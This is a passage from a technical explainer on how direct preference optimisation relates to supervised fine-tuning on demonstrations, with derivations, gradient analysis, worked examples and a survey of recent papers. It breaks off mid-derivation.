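# How direct preference optimisation relates to maximum-likelihood fine-tuning on demonstrations

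## Demonstrations, preference pairs and the two losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both adjust a language model after its initial training on a large body of text. For SFT, developers collect example responses and raise the probability that the model produces them. For DPO, they collect pairs of responses, record which one somebody preferred, and adjust the model until its probabilities agree with those preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score responses and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO caught on, and Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or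 a variant of it.

Each method trains the model by minimising a loss, a number computed from the model and the data. Both losses are cases of maximum likelihood, the statistical rule of picking the model under which the observed data are most probable, though their formulas look very different. Fine-tuning on demonstrations maximises the probability of the demonstrated responses, while direct preference optimisation maximises the probability of the recorded preferences between pairs of responses.

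### One prompt, two kinds of data

A demonstration is a prompt with one response that the model should learn to produce. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) use the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The response advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely and give a reason, and includes a short template with a space for the new deadline.

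A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one was preferred. In this example, the earlier polite answer is paired with one that begins "Just say you were busy and didn't have time". The label marks the polite answer as preferred, so it is called the chosen response and the other is called the rejected response.

Discarding the rejected response turns a preference pair into a demonstration. This is wise only if the preferred response is good in absolute terms, which the label doesn't show, since two poor responses make a valid pair as long as one is less poor. Rafailov and colleagues note that people often find it easier to judge between two responses than to write an expert one.

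### The SFT loss

Both losses need a number for how likely the model is to write a given response. Researchers call the model in training a policy, a word from reinforcement learning, when they read it as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

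$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

If the three tokens of a response have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the response has probability 0.1 and log-probability −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. Each further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so long responses tend to have low log-probabilities.

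Now write $q(y\mid x)$ for the distribution that the demonstrations come from, meaning whatever the people or the stronger model behind them would write. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of a demonstration:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Minimising this loss pulls the policy toward $q$, and it is easy to make that exact. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Measured from the data to the policy, for a single prompt, it is

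$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[\log q(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E_{y\sim q}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Averaged over prompts, the second part (with its minus sign) is the SFT loss. The first part is minus the entropy of the data, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so training can't change it. Any update that lowers the loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) states in a proposition.

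The population optimum of a loss is the policy that minimises it when data are unlimited and the model can represent any distribution. For SFT this is $\pi=q$, so ideal SFT reproduces the behaviour of whoever wrote the demonstrations, including their faults. Rafailov and colleagues give an example where this is undesirable. A model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert the misconception in half of its answers, as a perfect SFT fit to a representative sample of people would.

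The direction of the divergence matters too. If the demonstrators give some kind of answer with probability $a$ and the policy gives it with probability $b$, the divergence is at least

$$a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

which grows without limit as $b$ goes to zero. Dropping a habit of the demonstrators altogether is thus ruinously expensive, while the cost of adding a few odd answers of the model's own is mild. The usual name for the result is a mode-covering fit.

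### A model of choices and a goal

DPO starts from a theory of how people choose. Suppose that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, an unseen number for how good the rater finds it. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns rewards into probabilities of winning:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

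When two responses have equal rewards, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO relies on this property.

The Bradley–Terry model is a strong assumption, and it is fairly easy to violate. Zeng and colleagues construct an example with three raters, each of whom ranks three answers consistently. Two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. No assignment of rewards can fit these pooled preferences, because they form a cycle. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise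 human preferences*, simulated a milder case in which one rater liked iced coffee, the other liked hot, and the dataset didn't record who made each choice. The model fitted to the pooled choices produced lukewarm coffee, which neither rater liked. SFT on coffees that the two had made for themselves would ideally have produced iced coffee some of the time and hot coffee the rest.

Given rewards, what should the policy do with them? RLHF and DPO share one answer:

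$$\max_{\pi}\;\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen model usually produced by SFT. The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly the KL term penalises moving away from it, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the best policy closer to the reference model. An estimated reward is reliable only for the kind of text that raters have seen. Without the penalty, the policy would end up producing text where the estimate is wrong, or would collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The policy comes first in this KL term, the reverse of the SFT case, so the average is over what the model writes rather than what the demonstrators wrote.

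### From the goal to the DPO loss

In RLHF, developers fit $r$ to the preference data, then train the policy with reinforcement learning, sampling responses from the model throughout. Rafailov and colleagues found that some algebra makes both stages unnecessary. Lambert writes out the full derivation, which has four steps.

**The best policy has a formula.** Fix a prompt and divide the goal by $-\beta$, which turns it into the task of minimising the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Now define

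$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ turns the quantity to minimise into $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that rises with the response's reward.

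Suppose that, for the professor's email, the reference model gives the polite answer with probability 0.2, the blunt one with 0.3 and anything else with 0.5, and the rewards are 1, −1 and 0, respectively. With $\beta=1$, $Z$ is about 1.154 and the best policy has probabilities of about 0.47, 0.10 and 0.43. With $\beta=0.5$, the probabilities are about 0.73, 0.02 and 0.25.

This formula appeared in earlier work, but $Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. With Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses.

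**The reward becomes a log-ratio.** Take logarithms of the formula and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward function can be recovered from its best policy, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the $\beta\log Z(x)$ in both cancels, which removes the sum over $10^{51}$ responses. In the toy case with $\beta=1$, the log-ratios of the polite and the blunt answer are 0.857 and −1.143. Each is below the true reward by $\log Z=0.143$, so the difference between them is 2, the same as the difference between the true rewards.

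**The policy in training takes the place of $\pi^*$.** What remains is the probability of a preference label, written with nothing but two policies. Put the trainable $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and every response gets an implicit reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Write $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the margin, $m_\theta$. The DPO loss is the average negative log-probability of the observed labels, which depends on the policy through the margin alone:

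$$m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l),\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb E\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

The average is over the preference pairs in the data. The loss for one pair depends on four log-probabilities, one for each response under each model, and a program can compute the two from the reference model before training starts. If training starts from the reference model, every margin begins at zero and the loss begins at $\log 2\approx 0.69$, which is the loss from giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A pair with a margin of 2 has a loss of about 0.13.

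Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing rewards as log-ratios loses no generality, because some policy can express any given set of Bradley–Terry preferences. But the DPO loss constrains the policy only on the responses in the data, so with a finite dataset many policies may minimise it equally well. Zeng and colleagues repeat a small example with three possible responses. The reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two and never gives the third, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Any policy that sometimes gives the first response and never gives the second drives the DPO loss to its minimum, even if it gives the third nearly all the time. Solving the original objective directly rules this out, because a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability.

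Length also matters, because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens and so tends to be lower for longer responses. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated a rater with a language model trained only on long sentences, which chose between texts in proportion to their raw probabilities. It picked short sentences over long ones about 97% of the time. Dividing by the reference model's probability offsets part of this effect, because a long response is improbable under both models. Some developers also divide each log-ratio by the response's length.

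### Which variable each loss models

Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as having a "maximum likelihood objective", and people say the same of SFT. Both descriptions are correct, but the likelihoods are of different random variables.

Dumoulin and colleagues make this clear by splitting the process behind a preference dataset in two. First, something proposes a pair of responses. Then a rater picks one:

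$$D(y_1,y_2,\text{label})=\underbrace{\text{proposal}(y_1,y_2)}_{\text{which texts are in the pair}}\times\underbrace{P(\text{label}\mid y_1,y_2)}_{\text{which one wins}}.$$

The DPO loss involves only the second factor. It treats the two texts as inputs and a single yes-or-no label as the outcome to predict, whereas in SFT the text itself is the outcome. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show that fitting a reward to preference labels minimises a KL divergence from data to model, as SFT does. On their account, DPO fits a classifier of pairs that uses the policy's summed log-probabilities as its score.

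SFT uses $\pi_\theta$ directly as the probability model of the data, whereas DPO uses it to build a classifier whose output is the probability model of the data. Halving the probabilities of both responses in a pair does not change the DPO loss, because the margin stays the same, but it raises the SFT loss on the chosen response by 0.69.

The two losses therefore have different population optima. The target of SFT changes with the demonstrators, whereas the target of DPO stays at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$ however the pairs are proposed, provided that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and every possible pair has some chance of appearing. The second condition is a very strong assumption for text, since real datasets contain a vanishingly small share of all pairs. In practice, the choice of pairs matters a great deal because it determines where coverage is missing, but DPO never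 requires the policy to imitate the proposed responses.

### What the data have to be like

SFT makes sense if the response is worth imitating, while DPO makes sense even if neither response is good, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by separating the two conditions. They took a public preference dataset and removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. The remaining chosen responses were better than the rejected ones but worse than what the Llama models could already write. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. DPO's gain was small, but it scored more than eight points higher than SFT on the same chosen responses.

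A toy experiment in the same paper makes the mechanism visible. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct put about 5.9 bold headings in a response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the figure to 4.4, as imitation should. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. A comparison supplies a direction and no stopping point. (SFT on nine-heading responses overshot as well, to 24.6, so real SFT runs do not copy as neatly as the KL argument suggests.)

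Developers have since relied on this at scale. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes a point at which more SFT on reasoning texts from another model, Qwen3 32B, made the Olmo model worse. The same texts still provided a useful training signal when the developers paired them with much weaker ones and trained on the pairs with DPO. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using such pairs too, but the first attempt left the model less accurate than before DPO. The method worked only after the developers switched off two mechanisms that balance the load among the model's specialised sub-networks.

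"Beats another" does need some qualification. Geng and colleagues found that the chosen responses still had to clear a low bar, in that they could not be much worse than the model in training. A more serious problem is that a classifier of pairs will use anything that predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work this out for datasets in which one fixed model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first model shows some stylistic habit with frequency $p_c$ and the second with frequency $p_r$, then looking at the habit alone is enough to guess the label with accuracy

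$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points identify the winner 75% of the time. More data from the same two models won't help, since the gap between them is fixed. Training a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on pairs from just two models lowered that score by 0.14 points on average across the combinations tested.

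This is hard to reconcile with the success of the two-model recipe in *Olmo 3* and in the experiments of Geng and colleagues, and nobody has fully explained when the recipe works. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that when developers collect preference data, the chosen responses should be better than the rejected ones and should regularly differ from them only in ways the developer wants the model to change.

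According to *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, developers typically apply DPO after SFT. The SFT model then serves as both the starting point and the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they made one by SFT on the chosen responses.

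## What one training step does under each loss

Training lowers a loss in many small steps. At each step, a program computes the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if each parameter of the model increased, and then moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. For one demonstration $y$ and one preference pair, the gradients are

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

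$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The SFT gradient follows directly from the loss. For DPO, the chain rule multiplies the derivative of $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$ with respect to the margin, which is $-\sigma(-m_\theta)$, by the derivative of the margin with respect to the parameters, which is $\beta$ times the bracket. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the bracket, but they still affect the margin.

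The first term in the bracket is an SFT step on the chosen response, and the rest of the formula accounts for four differences between DPO and SFT. The most obvious difference is that the second term lowers the log-probability of the rejected response. Under SFT, other responses lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one.

DPO also weights each pair by $\sigma(-m_\theta)$, the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the wrong label. The weight is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.88 at −2 and 0.12 at 2, so the worst-ordered pairs contribute most to the step. SFT gives every demonstration a weight of 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) treats $\beta\,\sigma(-m_\theta)$ as a learning rate that varies by pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without the weight. This isn't surprising, because the unweighted step minimises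 $-\beta(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x))$, which has no lower limit since the log-probability of the rejected response can fall indefinitely.

The weight depends on the reference model, since the margin measures how far the policy has moved from it. Two identical policies can therefore receive steps of different sizes on the same pair if their reference models differ. SFT uses the earlier model only as a starting point.

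Finally, DPO constrains only the difference between two log-probabilities, so both can fall together without changing the loss or the weight.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses, A, B and C, each with its own adjustable score, or logit. The probability of a response is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all three exponentials. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A is the demonstration for SFT and the chosen response for DPO, B is the rejected response, and $\beta=0.1$. Training starts from the reference model, so the margin is zero and the DPO weight is 0.5.

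Raising A's logit by a small amount raises $\log\pi(A)$ by $1-0.5$ times that amount. Raising B's or C's logit lowers $\log\pi(A)$ by that response's probability times the amount. With a learning rate of 1, the SFT step on the logits of A, B and C is therefore (0.5, −0.3, −0.2). DPO subtracts the corresponding step for B, (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2), which leaves (1, −1, 0). Multiplying by $\beta$ and the weight gives a DPO step of (0.05, −0.05, 0).

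To find the effect on log-probabilities, subtract the average logit change from each logit change, where the average uses the current probabilities:

$$\Delta\log\pi_i\approx\Delta z_i-\sum_j\pi_j\,\Delta z_j.$$

The average is 0.12 for SFT and 0.01 for DPO.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| SFT step on the logits | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| DPO step on the logits | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
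| Change in log-probability, SFT | 0.38 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Change in log-probability, DPO | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The DPO step is about ten times smaller, but developers set the learning rate separately for each method, so the difference in size is much less informative than the pattern across the three responses. SFT lowers the logits of both B and C, and it lowers B's more only because B was more probable. DPO doesn't change C's logit, and C loses a little probability only because A gains more than B loses. If raters had rejected C instead of B, the SFT step would have been the same, but the DPO step would have been (0.05, 0, −0.05).

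Dividing the probabilities of A and B by 100 gives A 0.005, B 0.003 and C 0.992, so the model almost never gives the chosen response, A. The DPO loss is still 0.69, and its step on the logits is still (0.05, −0.05, 0). The SFT loss on A rises from 0.69 to 5.30, and the SFT step on A's logit nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.995. DPO does not counter such a shift of probability to other responses, which is one reason why the probability of chosen responses often falls during DPO training.

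### The same steps on real text

A real language model produces logits for the next token at every position, rather than one logit per response, using parameters that all positions and prompts share. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) shows that the SFT step has the same form at each position as in the example, raising the demonstrated token's logit by one minus its probability and lowering every other token's logit by its own probability. Ren shows that DPO applies the same terms to the two responses with opposite signs.

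In the example, much of the step cancelled because A and B competed for the same probability. In text, this happens only where both responses have the same preceding tokens. The two answers about the professor's email differ from the first word, so the cancellation happens only at that word. At later positions, the step only pushes the probability of the rejected response's tokens down.

If three tokens at one position in the rejected response have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the third is the one to push down, reversing an SFT step changes the logits by (0.70, 0.25, −0.95) and the probabilities to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second token loses probability although no rater objected to it, and the most probable token gains all the probability the other two lose. Ren calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the rejected token was already improbable.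 In a small experiment, Ren trained a model on random sequences from a 16-token vocabulary. Upward pushes alone flattened the model's predictions, whereas equal numbers of upward and downward pushes made them more sharply peaked.

Downward pushes also don't stop on their own. An upward push on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes more likely. A downward push has the same factor, which grows towards 1 as the token becomes less likely, so only the pair's weight can stop it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning (2025)*, a study of models that take images and text as input, argues that this weight often doesn't shrink enough when the rejected response was easy to tell apart from the chosen one.

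### When each loss stops pushing

With a single demonstration, SFT keeps raising the probability of that response toward 1. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* reports that gradients shrank during SFT as the probability of the target tokens rose. It also proves that the SFT loss at each position is convex in the logits, so it has no local minimum worse than the global one. If the demonstrators give several responses to the same prompt, the average step on the logits is $q-\pi_\theta$. This step is zero when the policy matches the demonstrators' distribution $q$, which is the population optimum of SFT.

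The DPO step depends instead on the margin. Suppose training in the three-response example has raised A's logit by 5 and lowered B's by 5. A now has 99.7% of the probability, and an SFT step would raise its logit by only 0.003. The DPO margin is only 1, so the weight is still 0.27 and the step on A's logit is 0.027, about ten times the SFT step. Almost all of this step's effect is on B, whose probability is already below 0.00003. With a small $\beta$, then, DPO can keep changing the logits long after SFT would have practically stopped.

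Disagreement among raters gives DPO a definite stopping point. If raters prefer A to B in a fraction $p$ of comparisons, the two kinds of label push in opposite directions, and the average push on the margin is proportional to

$$p\,\sigma(-m_\theta)-(1-p)\,\sigma(m_\theta)=p-\sigma(m_\theta).$$

The DPO gradient reaches zero when the predicted share of preferences equals the observed share, $p$. If every comparison has the same winner, $p=1$ and the gradient shrinks but never reaches zero.

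### When the reference model favours the rejected response

The weight can also fade while the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. To see this, write the log-ratio of a pair as

$$\Delta_\theta=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x),$$

with $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same quantity under the reference model. The margin is then $\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta=1$ and a reference log-ratio of −3, which means that the reference model makes the rejected response about 20 times as probable as the chosen one. Once training has raised the policy's log-ratio to −1, the rejected response is still 2.7 times as probable. But the margin is already 2, and the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. Yuan and colleagues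 call this premature satisfaction. They object to it because the reference model plays no part once the model is in use, when only the policy's own probabilities matter.

At the common setting of $\beta=0.1$, the weight for the same pair would be 0.45, so the effect would be weaker than in the example. However, log-ratios between whole responses are usually much larger than 3 in magnitude. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that these log-ratios have a standard deviation of about 47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a public preference dataset. If a pair's log-ratio starts at −47 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight falls to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both responses the same probability.

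Such pairs are common. Yuan and colleagues found a negative reference log-ratio for about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, even with a reference model that had already gone through preference training. However, these log-ratios are not corrected for length, so some may be negative only because the chosen response is longer.

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same problem. The best policy for the KL-penalised goal that DPO shares with RLHF has the log-ratio

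$$\Delta^*=\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

If the reference model favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\Delta^*$ is negative, and even the best policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. Yang and colleagues state a theorem that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if $\Delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data. When this condition fails, they argue, RLHF stops at $\Delta^*$ while the DPO loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises. They estimate that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$.

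The "only if" part of this theorem depends on counting each pair in one order only, as though raters always preferred the same response. But the DPO loss would then have no finite minimum for any pair, including those that satisfy the condition. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the derivation of DPO assumes, some raters choose the other response, and the average push reaches zero exactly at $\Delta^*$, whatever the sign of $\Delta^*$. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, suppose the true reward gap is 2. Raters then prefer the chosen response in 88% of labels, each of which pushes with a weight of 0.119, and the other response in 12%, each of which pushes the opposite way with a weight of 0.881. The two pushes cancel at a policy log-ratio of −1, which is the optimum of the KL-penalised goal, so by that standard the weight has not faded too early.

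What survives of the objection is practical. Real datasets often have one label per pair, and a developer may not want to stay close to a reference model that is badly wrong. Yang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data and using the result as both the starting point and the reference model. DPO then scored between 15% and 17% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which another model judges the answers, after a correction for length. A variant of their own, which subtracts an extra term from the margin so that the push lasts longer, scored between 24% and 28%. The extra term is

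$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. Taken literally, this would be astronomically large for responses of ordinary length and would fix every weight at about 1, so the version in the experiments presumably rescales it.

Yuan and colleagues propose a simpler change called HyPO, which replaces $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ in the margin with $\max\{0,\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}\}$. Nothing changes for pairs where the reference model favours the chosen response. For the others, the loss treats the reference model as neutral. In the example, the margin becomes −1 instead of 2, and the weight rises from 0.119 to 0.731. With the same 88%/12% split of labels, the pushes balance at a policy log-ratio close to 2 instead of −1. On such pairs, minimising the clipped loss therefore ranks the responses correctly but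 no longer gives the KL-penalised optimum.

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B from the same SFT model with and without the clip, at $\beta=0.01$. The clip raised the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response had the higher probability from 55.9% to 60.4%, and the clipped model won 55.9% of direct comparisons with the DPO model on AlpacaEval 2. The paper's headline gain is much larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but that version also uses a better reference model and adds a fixed margin. Without either addition, a little over half of the gain remained in tests on Llama-3 models.

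Yang and colleagues also tried clipping the reference log-ratio, which scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2 against 34.0% for their own variant. They did not include plain DPO in that comparison, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that clipping improves on DPO. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem with mislabelled data. If the reference model gives the "rejected" response a higher probability because the label is wrong, clipping removes the only thing that would have reduced the error's effect on training.

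## When the two objectives coincide

SFT and DPO normally take different training steps and end at different policies, but under special conditions they agree. Two losses can share an optimum, so unlimited training on either would end at the same policy, perhaps by different routes. They can have nearly the same gradient, so training follows nearly the same path. Or they can be the same function, so both the path and the optimum are identical. Which of these applies to SFT and DPO depends mostly on where the rejected responses come from and on the value of $\beta$.

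| What agrees | Source of the rejected responses | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| The optimum | The frozen reference model | 1 |
| The gradient, approximately | The policy itself, during training | Small |
| The loss | Every other possible response at once | 1, with a uniform reference model |

### The same optimum

Some preference datasets are built without a rater, by taking all the chosen responses from one source and all the rejected ones from a weaker source. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of chosen and rejected responses to a prompt, with the two responses drawn independently.

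These two distributions settle how often any response beats any other. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the data contain $y$ chosen over $y'$ with probability $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$ and the reverse with probability $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. At the DPO optimum the predicted and observed shares match, so the margin equals the logarithm of the observed odds:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}=\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}.$$

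Each side is some quantity for $y$ minus the same quantity for $y'$, so a single policy can satisfy the equation for every pair at once:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove this formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* and point out that it does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. This is true in that the data need not come from raters with rewards, but independent draws still produce labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward.

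Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, give a version that doesn't mention independence:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y')}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\left(\frac{P(y\succ y')}{P(y'\succ y)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This only works if the odds for different pairs are consistent. If $y$ beats $y'$ by 2 to 1 and $y'$ beats $y''$ by 3 to 1, then $y$ must beat $y''$ by 6 to 1, or no policy satisfies all three equations.

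Now suppose that the rejected responses come from the reference model and that $\beta=1$. Then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the DPO optimum is $\pi_w$. SFT on the same chosen responses has the same optimum. (Self-play fine-tuning, a method for training on demonstrations alone, builds its pairs in this way.)

In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the demonstrators' probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A pair has A chosen and B rejected with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and B chosen and A rejected with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the odds of A being chosen over B are 2.1 to 1. Multiplying the reference model's ratio of A to B, 0.5/0.3, by 2.1 gives 3.5, which is the demonstrators' ratio of 0.7 to 0.2. The other pairs work the same way, so DPO with $\beta=1$ returns the demonstrators' distribution, (0.7,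 0.2, 0.1).

With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum is about (0.842, 0.115, 0.043). With $\beta=0.1$, A gets over 99.9% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, and ignoring normalisation, DPO moves the policy from the reference model in the direction of the demonstrators' distribution by $1/\beta$ times the distance between them. The policy matches the demonstrators' distribution if $\beta=1$, and moves twice as far if $\beta=0.5$ and ten times as far if $\beta=0.1$. If $\beta=2$, it moves only half as far, to about (0.605, 0.250, 0.145).

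Overshooting needn't favour the demonstrators' most common response. Suppose they give A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The reference model gives A just as often as they do, but they give C 1.5 times as often as the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy puts about 96% of its probability on C. DPO amplifies whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones, much as it did when Geng and colleagues trained on pairs that differed by one bold heading.

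Even where the optimum is the same, the two methods measure distance from it differently. Pan and colleagues show that $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is also the policy that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_l)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $\pi_l=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\beta=1$, the last two terms cancel and leave $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_w)$. SFT minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_w\,\|\,\pi)$. Both are zero at $\pi_w$ and nowhere else, so the direction doesn't matter if the model can reach $\pi_w$. (The DPO loss is a third function, which shares its minimum with the expression above but is not equal to it.)

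### Nearly the same gradient

An online version of DPO keeps the demonstrations as the chosen responses but samples the rejected responses from the current policy. Pan and colleagues prove that when $\beta$ is small, the gradient of this version is close to a multiple of the SFT gradient.

The proof starts from the weight in the DPO gradient, which is nearly a straight line when the margin is small:

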